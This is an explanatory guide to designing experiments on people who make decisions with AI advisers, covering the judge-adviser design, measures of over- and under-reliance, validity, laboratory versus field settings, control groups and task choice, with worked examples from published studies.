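# How to design experiments on people working with AI advisers: time limits, final decisions and realism

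## What these experiments measure and how one is put together

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure how people's judgements change when an AI system recommends an answer. The system, called the AI adviser from here on, only recommends, and the person makes the decision. Researchers give participants a series of cases to judge, vary the advice or the conditions under which it arrives, and compare the answers. The cases vary widely. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than a hundred papers, in which the tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, classifying cancer images, approving loans, judging speed dates and recommending medicines to invented aliens.

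Developers of AI systems use these experiments to learn which kinds of help (a bare recommendation, a confidence figure, an explanation) make people more accurate, and designers use them to choose what to show on the screen. Lai and colleagues also mention regulation, since regulators deciding when AI may assist with a decision need evidence about how people behave when it does. Hospitals and armed forces that buy these systems need the same evidence. A hospital must decide whether a radiologist sees the software's reading before or after forming a view, and a military staff must decide how long an operator has to contest a recommendation. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* partly for funders, journals and policymakers, who have to judge such studies without having run them.

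### One participant, fifty trials

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether three or five AI advisers help people more than one does. Their study follows the usual design closely enough to serve as an example.

Participants found the job on Lancers, a Japanese site where people do small online tasks for pay. They read about the study's purpose, its risks and their rights, and consented. They then worked through a tutorial and took a short quiz, which they had to pass with full marks. One quiz question was whether they could change their prediction after seeing the advice. Next came three practice cases with the correct answers revealed afterwards, then 50 cases that counted, then a ten-item questionnaire. The session took about 50 minutes and paid US$5.50. Of the 365 people who finished, the researchers dropped 17 for careless or mechanical answering and analysed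 the other 348.

She was randomly assigned to one version of the experiment, called a condition. In the first of the paper's two studies, each condition combined one of three prediction tasks with one, three or five advisers, and had between 26 and 32 people. Random assignment allows researchers to draw a causal conclusion. One group may contain sharper people than another, but only by luck, and the researchers can calculate how large a gap luck alone would plausibly produce.

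A trial is one case judged by one participant, from the first screen to the last recorded answer. In the task about incomes, with a single adviser, it runs like this:

1. The case appears: seven facts about an American from census data of around 1994, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours.
2. The participant predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rates her confidence from 0 to 6.
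3. The adviser's prediction appears with a short explanation in plain language. She has to pick out the facts that the explanation relied on, as proof that she read it.
4. She makes her final prediction, the same or a different one, and rates her confidence again.

The advisers in this study were real but modest models. Each was a decision tree, which sorts a case using a series of simple questions, and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the explanations.

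Most of an experimenter's design choices affect a particular step in this sequence. With a hard deadline, after which the participant can no longer answer, the countdown can start when the case appears or when the advice appears, and that changes how she divides her time between the two. The prediction she makes before seeing the advice is a locked first answer, which stays on record even if her final answer differs. Some studies skip the first answer, show the case and the advice together, and collect a single answer.

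### The judge-adviser design

The sequence of answer, advice and second answer is called the judge-adviser design, and it predates research on AI advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced it in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study advice between people. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that psychologists had studied individuals deciding alone and groups of equals deciding together, but neither case matched a manager who listens to a colleague and then decides on her own responsibility. The design therefore has unequal roles. The "judge" forms an opinion, hears one or more advisers and makes the final decision.

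In an early study of human advice, *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because people dislike rejecting help outright. If people are also reluctant to reject help from software, a small shift towards an AI adviser's answer is weak evidence that the participant found it convincing.

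Treffenstädt notes that in many of these experiments the "adviser" was a series of computer-generated numbers or answers saved from an earlier experiment. Critics objected that such an adviser cannot react to the judge. This objection applies to AI systems that answer questions and argue for their advice, but it has little force for those that only display a prediction, because the real product would not react either.

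Most studies in the field now use this design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them asked participants for an answer before showing the advice. Without that first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether a participant changed her mind or agreed with the adviser all along.

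### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the adviser when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an adviser is right on 35 of 50 cases, and a participant's final answers match it on 30 of those 35 and on 6 of the other 15. She has under-relied 5 times and over-relied 6 times. If each case has only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice, so she scores 30 plus 9, or 39 out of 50. If she had copied the adviser every time, she would have scored 35, with 15 cases of over-reliance and no under-reliance. A participant who becomes more suspicious of all the advice will over-rely less and under-rely more, and her score may hardly change.

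There is a complication. On some of those 6 cases she may have held the same wrong opinion before the advice appeared. Raees and Papangelis describe an older way of counting, in which any final answer that matches wrong advice is over-reliance, and a newer one that looks only at cases where the person and the adviser disagreed at first. The newer count is the better guide to whether she can tell good advice from bad, though it throws away a good many trials. (The formulas belong with the discussion of measures, later on.)

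When Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants a single adviser in the income task, those whose first answer was wrong switched to the adviser's correct answer 59% of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 49% of the time. In a task about whether defendants would reoffend, the figures were 36% and 73%. The advisers were equally accurate in both tasks, but people leaned towards over-reliance in the income task and under-reliance in the reoffending task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the caution to the gravity of a judicial decision. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people.

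Researchers hope for complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. With a single adviser, there was little sign of it in the income task or the speed-dating task. Final accuracy in the income task averaged about 71%, while copying the adviser on every case would have given 70%. In the speed-dating task, the median was 64%, which is worse than copying.

### Four kinds of validity

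The standard vocabulary for judging which conclusions experimental results support comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is a property of the conclusion, not the method, so it is a mistake to call a study valid because it was randomised. They distinguish four kinds of validity, and one experiment can support a conclusion of one kind while giving almost no support to another.

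Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together. In the income task, people with three advisers reached about 74% accuracy, against 71% with one, with a p-value of 0.012. This means that if the number of advisers made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12 times in 1,000. In the dating task the p-value was 0.002. Kelly and colleagues want a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early findings in a young field set precedents. Only the dating result meets that standard, although both are below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Tsuchiya and Baba found no significant difference between panel sizes in the reoffending task, but with 27 to 29 people in a group, they could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

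Internal validity is the extent to which an experiment shows that the thing the experimenter varied caused the difference in results. Random assignment makes this causal claim credible for the number of advisers. The same paper also reports that people followed a panel of three more often when it was unanimous than when it was split, but the evidence that unanimity caused this is weaker because unanimity was not randomly assigned. It depended on the cases and on the particular trees drawn for each participant, and cases on which three models agree may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

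Randomised groups can also stop being comparable during the experiment, for example if a tight deadline drives slow readers to quit one of them. Participants may consult a chatbot in another window, which Tsuchiya and Baba prohibited. Some participants may be AI agents. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), an online study of how people divide tasks between humans and AI, included a hidden checkbox to discourage such agents from taking part.

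Construct validity is the degree to which the people, tasks and measures in a study match the terms researchers use for them, such as "experts", "time pressure" or "high-stakes decisions". In the reoffending task, Japanese-speaking online workers made predictions about defendants in one Florida county after a reminder of how much such predictions matter. Calling these high-stakes decisions is a shaky inference, since no defendant's liberty depended on the answer. Similarly, if participants facing a countdown clock miss the deadline mainly because they read slowly, a study of "time pressure" has partly measured reading speed.

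External validity is whether an effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so claims about doctors or loan officers usually rest on data from people who do neither job. Tsuchiya and Baba made a modest check of external validity by running three tasks, and the gain from a third adviser appeared clearly in two.

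Many researchers also speak of "ecological validity", often meaning external validity or just realism. Shadish and colleagues point out that the phrase originally described a method of choosing settings and participants that reflect the place where the results will apply. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020), a critique of the term, quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser's warning that an artificial situation may be so unlike everyday life that its results are irrelevant there. Used carefully, the term adds to the other four a practical question about whether the cases, people and interruptions resemble those of the workplace the researcher has in mind. Resemblance is not the same as generality, because results from a faithful replica of one hospital's reading room may not apply at the next hospital, and a bare on-screen task can reveal an effect that occurs in many settings.

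### Control against realism

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, observed that internal and external validity are "frequently at odds", in that a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. This conflict is the central difficulty in designing experiments with AI advisers, and it affects even the design of a single trial.

The locked first answer shows whether the advice changed anything. It also commits the participant to an opinion she might never have formed at work, where the recommendation may already be on the screen when she opens the file. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared people who formed a view before receiving advice with people who did not, and those without a prior view used the advice better. Campbell and Stanley had warned decades earlier that measuring people before a treatment can change how they respond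 to it, so the result may not hold for people who were not measured first.

The adviser's error rate involves a similar trade-off. If the adviser is wrong on 15 of 50 cases, the researcher gets 15 chances per participant to observe over-reliance within an hour. If it were wrong once in a hundred cases, the same 15 chances would take 1,500 cases. Researchers therefore have a good reason to use a poor adviser, but a participant who sees an error every three or four cases is probably more alert than a clerk who sees one a week.

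Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for the length of a study, since an update halfway through would muddle the comparison. But this makes the study less realistic, because software at work changes whenever the vendor releases a new version, and users have to notice the change.

The laboratory format as a whole also differs from how people take advice at work. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies of advice, about 82% of which used laboratory experiments. The typical laboratory participant gets unrequested advice from a stranger, decides within minutes and has at most a small payment at stake. In the studies of organisations, managers seek advice from people they usually know, a decision may take months, and a bad one can damage their status or reputation. Someone who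 uses an AI adviser at work also has a history with it, because she remembers its earlier mistakes.

Laboratory experiments tend to be better at establishing causes, and workplace studies tend to be more relevant to real work, which is roughly how *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes them. But Shadish and colleagues argue that where a study takes place is logically independent of whether it can establish causes, because a field experiment can randomise as well as a laboratory can. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) is an example of a randomised field experiment. Its author hired 450 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that 30% would receive a second job offer at double the pay. A specialist advised on those offers, and random assignment determined what the specialist would see, including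 whether they could see how often a worker had changed an answer to match the AI. Few laboratory studies include an evaluator of that kind, though the job lasted only half an hour.

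## Choosing between a laboratory, a simulated workplace and a field trial

Researchers can randomise in any of these settings, so the choice between them should start from the claim the study has to support. If a researcher wants to claim that people copy wrong advice more often with ten seconds to decide than with sixty, she can recruit almost any attentive adults and use cases about anything with a known answer. If she wants to claim that radiologists give an AI's reading too little weight, she needs radiologists and X-rays, though the X-rays can be of patients whom other doctors treated years ago. If she wants to claim that installing the software at a particular hospital will reduce missed diagnoses there, she has to install it for some of the hospital's radiologists and not for others, then wait to see how many diagnoses each group misses.

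A trial in a working hospital, though more realistic, may produce weaker evidence about over-reliance on AI advice than a laboratory session with old cases. To count over-reliance, researchers have to know when the adviser was wrong, and in live work this may not emerge for months, if ever. They also need enough wrong advice to count, and they cannot plant it in the files of real patients.

### List's four designs

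The economists Glenn Harrison and John List divided experiments into four types in 2004. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) separates the types by whether participants come from the population of interest, whether they act in their natural environment, and whether they know they are in a study.

| Design | Participants | Task and surroundings | Do they know? | Distortions that remain |
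|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whoever is convenient, often students | The researcher's own construction | Yes | People, environment, awareness, volunteering |
| Artefactual field experiment | Population of interest | The researcher's own construction | Yes | Environment, awareness, volunteering |
| Framed field experiment | Population of interest | Ordinary work with its ordinary stakes | Yes | Awareness, volunteering |
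| Natural field experiment | Population of interest | Ordinary work with its ordinary stakes | No | None of these four |

The last column comes from a simple piece of accounting. List writes the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in ordinary work as a sum:

laboratory estimate − effect in ordinary work = Δ(people) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(volunteering)

Each Δ is the part of the gap that comes from one departure from ordinary work, and each step down the table removes at least one Δ. "Ordinary work" means work at the particular place the researcher studied. A shop that experiments on its Atlanta customers in 2026 learns about those customers. Applying the result to Phoenix in 2030 requires a separate argument.

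These gaps can be large. In the dictator game, a laboratory test of generosity in which one player divides money with a stranger, 60 to 80% of players usually give something. When players had earned the money first and had full anonymity, more than 95% gave nothing. Similarly, a participant who knows that a researcher is recording her decisions may check AI recommendations that she would accept without checking at her own desk.

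Online studies fall within these same types. By List's definitions, Tsuchiya and Baba's prediction tasks on Lancers were laboratory experiments, although participants did them online. Recruiting a sample that matches the census on age and education would do little to change this, because people who agree to a paid online study probably differ in their preferences and free time from people of the same age and education who decline.

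### The case for using all four

Besides random assignment, a causal estimate requires that participants do not affect one another's results, that everyone receives their assigned condition, and that the researcher records an outcome for everyone. The researcher can enforce these requirements in a laboratory, but in a natural field experiment she can only look for evidence that they are met, because workers talk to each other, ignore new software and leave their jobs.

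A laboratory researcher can also set up the conditions that a theory assumes. For example, she can build an adviser that is right on exactly 35 of 50 cases and tell participants so. If they still follow it less than the theory predicts, the theory is probably wrong about people. In a field trial, participants might follow the adviser less than predicted because they had a different idea of its accuracy.

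An artefactual field experiment can show which laboratory findings come from inexperience. List's example is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. Professional bidders succumbed to it in an unfamiliar laboratory auction but avoided it when the format resembled their own market. Similarly, the expertise of doctors recruited for an experiment may not carry over to an abstract task. A framed field experiment avoids this problem by using the participants' own work, but they are still volunteers under observation. Only a natural field experiment measures the effect on everyone who would ordinarily be there, behaving as they ordinarily do.

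List concludes that the designs complement one another. Laboratory researchers control the environment but not who volunteers, and field researchers have the reverse problem. He accepts Campbell and Stanley's point that internal and external validity can conflict within one study, but argues that across a research programme each makes the other more valuable. On this view, a difference in results between settings is a finding. If radiologists over-rely on AI advice half as much as online workers do on the same task, the difference measures what radiologists bring to it.

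That argument is persuasive for a whole field of research, but less helpful to a team with money for one study. Natural field experiments on AI advice also face an ethical limit. List defends studying people without their knowledge partly by arguing that organisations already impose untested changes on millions of people, and US rules allow review boards to waive consent when the risk is minimal. Such a waiver would cover a comparison of two screen layouts in a warehouse, but not showing doctors deliberately wrong advice about real patients.

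### Professionals reading past cases

The best-developed example of a simulated workplace comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists used their own computers to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. In a two-by-two design, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

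The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's probabilities but gave those probabilities too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. Diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

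To study how a radiologist changes her mind, the researchers wanted her opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. A hospital rarely has a reason to collect both. But people remember cases, so the researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

- **No repeats.** Each radiologist read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. Memory cannot interfere, but no patient gets two readings from the same person.
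- **Repeats after a break.** Each radiologist read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. This gives the ideal comparison, provided that people forget.
- **AI always second.** Each radiologist read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Forgetting no longer matters, but the benefit of a second look gets mixed up with the benefit of the AI.

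The two-week break seems to have worked. Radiologists' answers leaned towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

In List's terms, the study falls between an artefactual and a framed field experiment. The participants were radiologists and the screen resembled their usual one, but they reported probabilities on a slider and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing the participants with the Stanford radiologists who had read the same cases for actual patients, and found similar quality. Other researchers who use past cases could easily do the same. The "correct" diagnosis was the average opinion of five chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test. The study is strong evidence that radiologists combine information badly,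 but weaker evidence of what would happen in a particular hospital today, partly because the algorithm dates from 2019.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary work. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a full working day on real product problems from their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. The best proposals were to go to business unit leaders, which gave participants a professional reason to try hard. Individuals with AI produced work as good as pairs without it. However, one day is too short to show how people use AI once the novelty has worn off.

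### A laboratory task with a field outcome

Researchers can also have people work in one setting and measure the results in another. For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recruited 2,234 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. Each worked with either another participant or an AI agent, which could write text and choose pictures as well as make suggestions. The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of these on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times.

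People with an AI partner each made 50% more advertisements. Independent raters scored the text of these advertisements higher and the images lower. When the advertisements ran on X, Ju and Aral found no significant difference in clicks or cost per click between teams with and without an AI partner. Their statistical model adjusted for the raters' scores, so this is not quite the total difference, but the scores affected clicks so little that the conclusion would hardly change.

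In this study, the X users were in a field experiment and the workers were in a laboratory. The clicks are good evidence of how the public responds to the advertisements. But the workers were Prolific participants rather than marketing staff, so the study doesn't show how an advertising agency would divide its work with an AI. A researcher who plans a real-world outcome measure should be clear about which group's part in the experiment it makes more realistic.

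### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a framed field experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. With the tools available from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2025) worried that readers would overgeneralise this result and conclude that AI tools are not capable or useful.

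METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers were declining to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

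List's model includes a rule for who volunteers, which helps to explain what went wrong. People join a study if they expect it, including the pay, to be worth at least as much to them as what they would do otherwise. Those who expect to gain most from a treatment are usually the keenest to join, but these developers already had AI, and joining meant giving it up half the time. If AI is worth $120 an hour to a developer, joining costs her an average of $60 an hour, so she would accept METR's original pay of $150 an hour but decline the later rate of $50. If we ignore other inconveniences, the lower rate excludes everyone who values AI at more than $100 an hour, who are probably the people it helps most.

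METR attributes the refusals mainly to rising expectations of AI and partly to the pay cut, and thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It collected plenty of data, but nobody can say how much the missing people and tasks distorted it. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* says that METR could not repeat its study, which is too strong, and that it published a survey in May 2026 instead.

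METR is considering alternatives that include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks chosen by the researcher. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but the work would be less natural. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce developers' selection of tasks, but it would lead to more refusals, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

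### What the control group works with

If people already use AI as an ordinary tool, a comparison group without it may work in conditions that no longer exist outside the experiment, so the experimenter has to decide what that group gets instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, experiments on how access to language models changes human performance. In the interviewees' studies, some control groups had only a basic internet search, while others had human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant is always relative to some earlier tool.

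The choice of control group should depend on the decision the study will inform. A hospital considering its first AI system needs a control group without AI. A hospital replacing one system with another needs a control group that uses the old system, including any AI features in it. Comparing the new system with unaided doctors would exaggerate the benefit of switching, because the hospital's doctors already use the old system.

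To test how to present advice, an experiment should give both groups the same adviser and vary only the presentation, such as whether a confidence figure appears. Many experiments on AI advisers do this. They avoid METR's recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they cannot show whether having the adviser is better than having none.

To claim complementarity, a researcher must compare the person and AI working together with the person alone and with the AI alone. If the adviser makes predictions, the AI-alone comparison takes almost no extra work, because the researcher can score those predictions on the same cases. Researchers can more easily forget to include a group of people working alone. Ju and Aral did not have one and acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how much the AI added to what a person would have done unaided.

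Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted researchers to state exactly which tools or working methods the AI replaces, and some proposed standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings. The description should include browser-level details, because an "internet only" group has access to AI if its search engine puts an AI-written summary above the results.

### Spillover, contamination and expectations

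Participants can also spoil the comparison between groups during the experiment. Spillover happens when AI affects the control group indirectly, for instance when a colleague passes on a strategy she learned from the adviser. Contamination happens when control participants use AI themselves. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug.

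Both problems tend to make a helpful adviser look less helpful. Suppose that advice raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and that 30% of the control group secretly obtain the same advice. The control group then averages 73%, and the study finds a gain of 7 points where the true gain is 10. The risk grows with the length and realism of a study, because people who work together for months have more to talk about and more chances to cheat. (A long study also gives the vendor time to update the model.)

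The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- **Amnesty.** After the study, participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay, and the researcher can exclude their data.
- **Separation.** The groups work at different times, or come from different places, so that they do not meet.
- **Restricted devices.** Control participants work on locked-down laptops or on a network that blocks AI sites.
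- **Incentives.** The researcher makes it worthwhile to follow the rules. Bonuses for accuracy can do the opposite, since they give the control group a reason to cheat.

Excluding people who admit to cheating can bias the comparison. If they were the people who found the cases hardest, removing them leaves a control group that is better than average, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The researcher should report the result for everyone as originally assigned, next to the result without the rule-breakers. It is better to prevent cheating with restricted devices, though these work poorly for people at home with a phone within reach.

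One interviewee also recommended using phased roll-outs. Companies often introduce software to one group of staff at a time, and those still waiting can serve as the control group at little extra cost. This works if the order depends on something unrelated to performance, such as when technicians can visit each site, but not if enthusiastic departments go first. A researcher who is involved early enough should therefore ask the company to draw lots for the order. Assigning whole departments also reduces spillover between colleagues, though the effective sample size is then closer to the number of departments than to the number of people.

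Expectations are harder to deal with. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in, but people can usually tell whether they are working with an AI. Ju and Aral did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, and 94.5% of those with an AI partner still identified it, though that figure is somewhat inflated because it includes people who chose the neutral midpoint of the scale. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder or check less, and her results then partly reflect that expectation.

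Paskov and colleagues report only partial remedies, such as keeping graders from knowing which group produced the work. Giving both groups an adviser and varying one of its features also helps, because everyone then expects help from an AI. Self-reports need particular caution. In METR's first trial, developers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster, although the recorded times showed a slowdown. A hospital or company deciding whether to introduce an adviser has less reason to remove the effect of staff expectations, because staff will also have expectations when they use the adviser in their normal work. Expectations are a problem when a researcher wants to attribute the whole effect to the quality of the advice.

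### Matching the setting to the claim

| Claim the study must support | Setting | Comparison condition | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorter deadline makes people follow wrong advice more often | Laboratory or online experiment with general participants | Same cases and adviser, longer deadline | The effect may depend on inexperience |
| Professionals give AI advice too little or too much weight | Simulated workplace with professionals and past cases | The same people judging without AI | They remember cases, and nothing real is at stake |
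| An adviser helps staff more than their present software does | Framed field experiment on their own tasks | Present software, with any AI it contains | People refuse to take part or hold back tasks |
| Introducing the adviser will reduce errors in this organisation | Field trial that introduces it to departments in random order | Departments still waiting | Spillover, missing outcomes and too few known errors |
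| The person and the AI together do better than either alone | Any setting where the correct answers are known | Person alone and AI alone | The researcher omits one of the two comparisons |
| One way of presenting advice works better than another, among people who will not work without AI | Any setting, with AI in both groups | The same adviser with one feature changed | The result does not show whether having AI helps at all |

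## Choosing the task and building the AI adviser

Participants need cases to judge and an adviser that is sometimes wrong about them. Researchers often start from whatever cases are available. Lai and colleagues found that this is why so many studies ask people to predict reoffending and so few concern hiring, where AI is just as controversial but public data are scarce. A convenient dataset can still be a good choice if it makes a usable task.

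### What a usable task needs

Researchers need to know the right answer to every case to tell over-reliance from good judgement. Some right answers come from events, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Others come from human labels, such as whether a photograph contains a horse. Lai and colleagues advise against using human-labelled tasks to study AI advice, because people already do them well without help. Questions of taste, such as whether a song recommendation is good, have no right answer.

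The cases must also be hard enough that both the person and the adviser make mistakes, preferably different ones. Suppose a person working alone is right 65% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.20, or 7%, of cases. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would score 93%, 13 points better than copying the adviser. With a 98% accurate adviser, the possible gain over copying is about one point, which leaves the study little room to find complementarity. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026), an essay on deception in these experiments, observes that statistical models often outperform people so clearly that the best strategy is to let the model decide. Some researchers weaken the model by withholding data from it, which also gives the participant something to contribute.

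A pilot shows how hard the cases are. In the pilot for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They were right 47% of the time on average, but accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%.

Participants also need information they can use to check the advice. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier, 21 of them wrong. Novices, mostly computing students, trusted the classifier and overestimated its accuracy, while people who had studied entomology were more sceptical. Over-reliance among novices on this task would mainly show that they couldn't identify insects.

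Finally, participants should understand the consequences of a mistake. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 papers on human-AI decisions and found that about two thirds did not specify how risky the task was. In one study that did, participants checked requests to install software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, a malicious hacker was targeting them, and in the low-stakes version, they would get a party invitation for doing well.

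### Predicting the AI instead of making the decision

Researchers who study explanations of AI advice often use a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the decision they care about. Typically, participants see a case and an explanation and predict what the AI will answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such a task predict how people decide.

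Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated adviser was right on 18 of 24 plates and gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised. An attentive participant could sometimes catch an error from the explanation, for example when the list gave avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

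In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the plate, the explanation and the true answer about the plate's fat content, and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. But 58% trusted the inductive AI more, and 62% said they would rather use it.

In the actual decision task, 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. The 18 who had no adviser were right 46% of the time. The 19 who saw recommendations without explanations reached 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations, half of them inductive and half deductive, reached 74%. This time 65% trusted the deductive AI more and 63% preferred it. But when the adviser was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones.

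The proxy task therefore gave the wrong forecast of which AI people would like, and its accuracy scores gave no hint that one explanation would lead to more over-reliance. Ratings from the decision task were no better as a guide, because people preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. (A designer who had followed the proxy ratings would have picked the inductive explanation, which was better for catching errors, but only by luck.)

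Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task demands more attention, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making their own decision. They also had 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the inductive explanations, as in the proxy task. Perhaps thinking aloud made them study the explanations, though 11 people is very few.

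The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in the decision task either, so the proxy task was partly right. The difference in over-reliance is based on three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation. People without an adviser did worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, so participants had little knowledge with which to challenge the adviser.

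### Later tests

Salimzadeh and colleagues found proxy tasks in 14% of the studies they reviewed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses one, while acknowledging that the results may not carry over to decisions made with an AI. It argues that an explanation must at least help people predict the AI, since one that fails to do so under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That is a reasonable way to reject explanations that fail this test, but it doesn't help to choose between two that pass, which was the situation with the meals.

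Replacing participants with simulated users is riskier still. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations using software that simulated users, then ran the same comparisons with people. Only 7 of the 17 differences found in simulation held among all participants, although 13 held among the better-performing half. Simulated users may help narrow down a list of designs, but they seem to resemble the better performers, who need the least help.

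Even when professionals do their own job, an experiment can mislead if details of the task are unrealistic. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three fraud analysts review online purchases using a model's risk score, with and without explanations of the score, and credited the explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. They lowered the share of fraudulent purchases from half to the true rate of 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions, so that blocking an honest $2,000 order counted for more than blocking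 an honest $20 one.

With these changes, they found no evidence that the explanations helped. They changed several things at once, so it's unclear which one mattered, and they tested too few analysts to draw conclusions about the whole profession. But a researcher making a claim about a workplace should copy its mix of cases, its available answers and its costs, as well as its subject matter.

### Why findings do not transfer between tasks

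Two tasks can both involve real decisions and still give different results. Salimzadeh and colleagues argue that researchers overlook task complexity, which they describe with three quantities from the work of Robert Wood:

- **Component complexity** is the number of distinct pieces of information a person has to process.
- **Coordinative complexity** is the number of steps she has to complete.
- **Dynamic complexity** is how much the information or the steps change along the way.

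If a participant sees an AI's prediction and seven facts about a defendant, the component complexity is 8. If she makes a first decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision, the coordinative complexity is 3. If nothing changes as she works, the dynamic complexity is 0.

As tasks become more complex, people have more information to process, so they need more help but find it harder to notice when that help is wrong. An explanation adds information, so it can increase the mental load it is meant to reduce. A display that reduces over-reliance on a task with three facts may therefore fail on one with twenty. The meals task scored 3 on component complexity and some reoffending tasks scored 11, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

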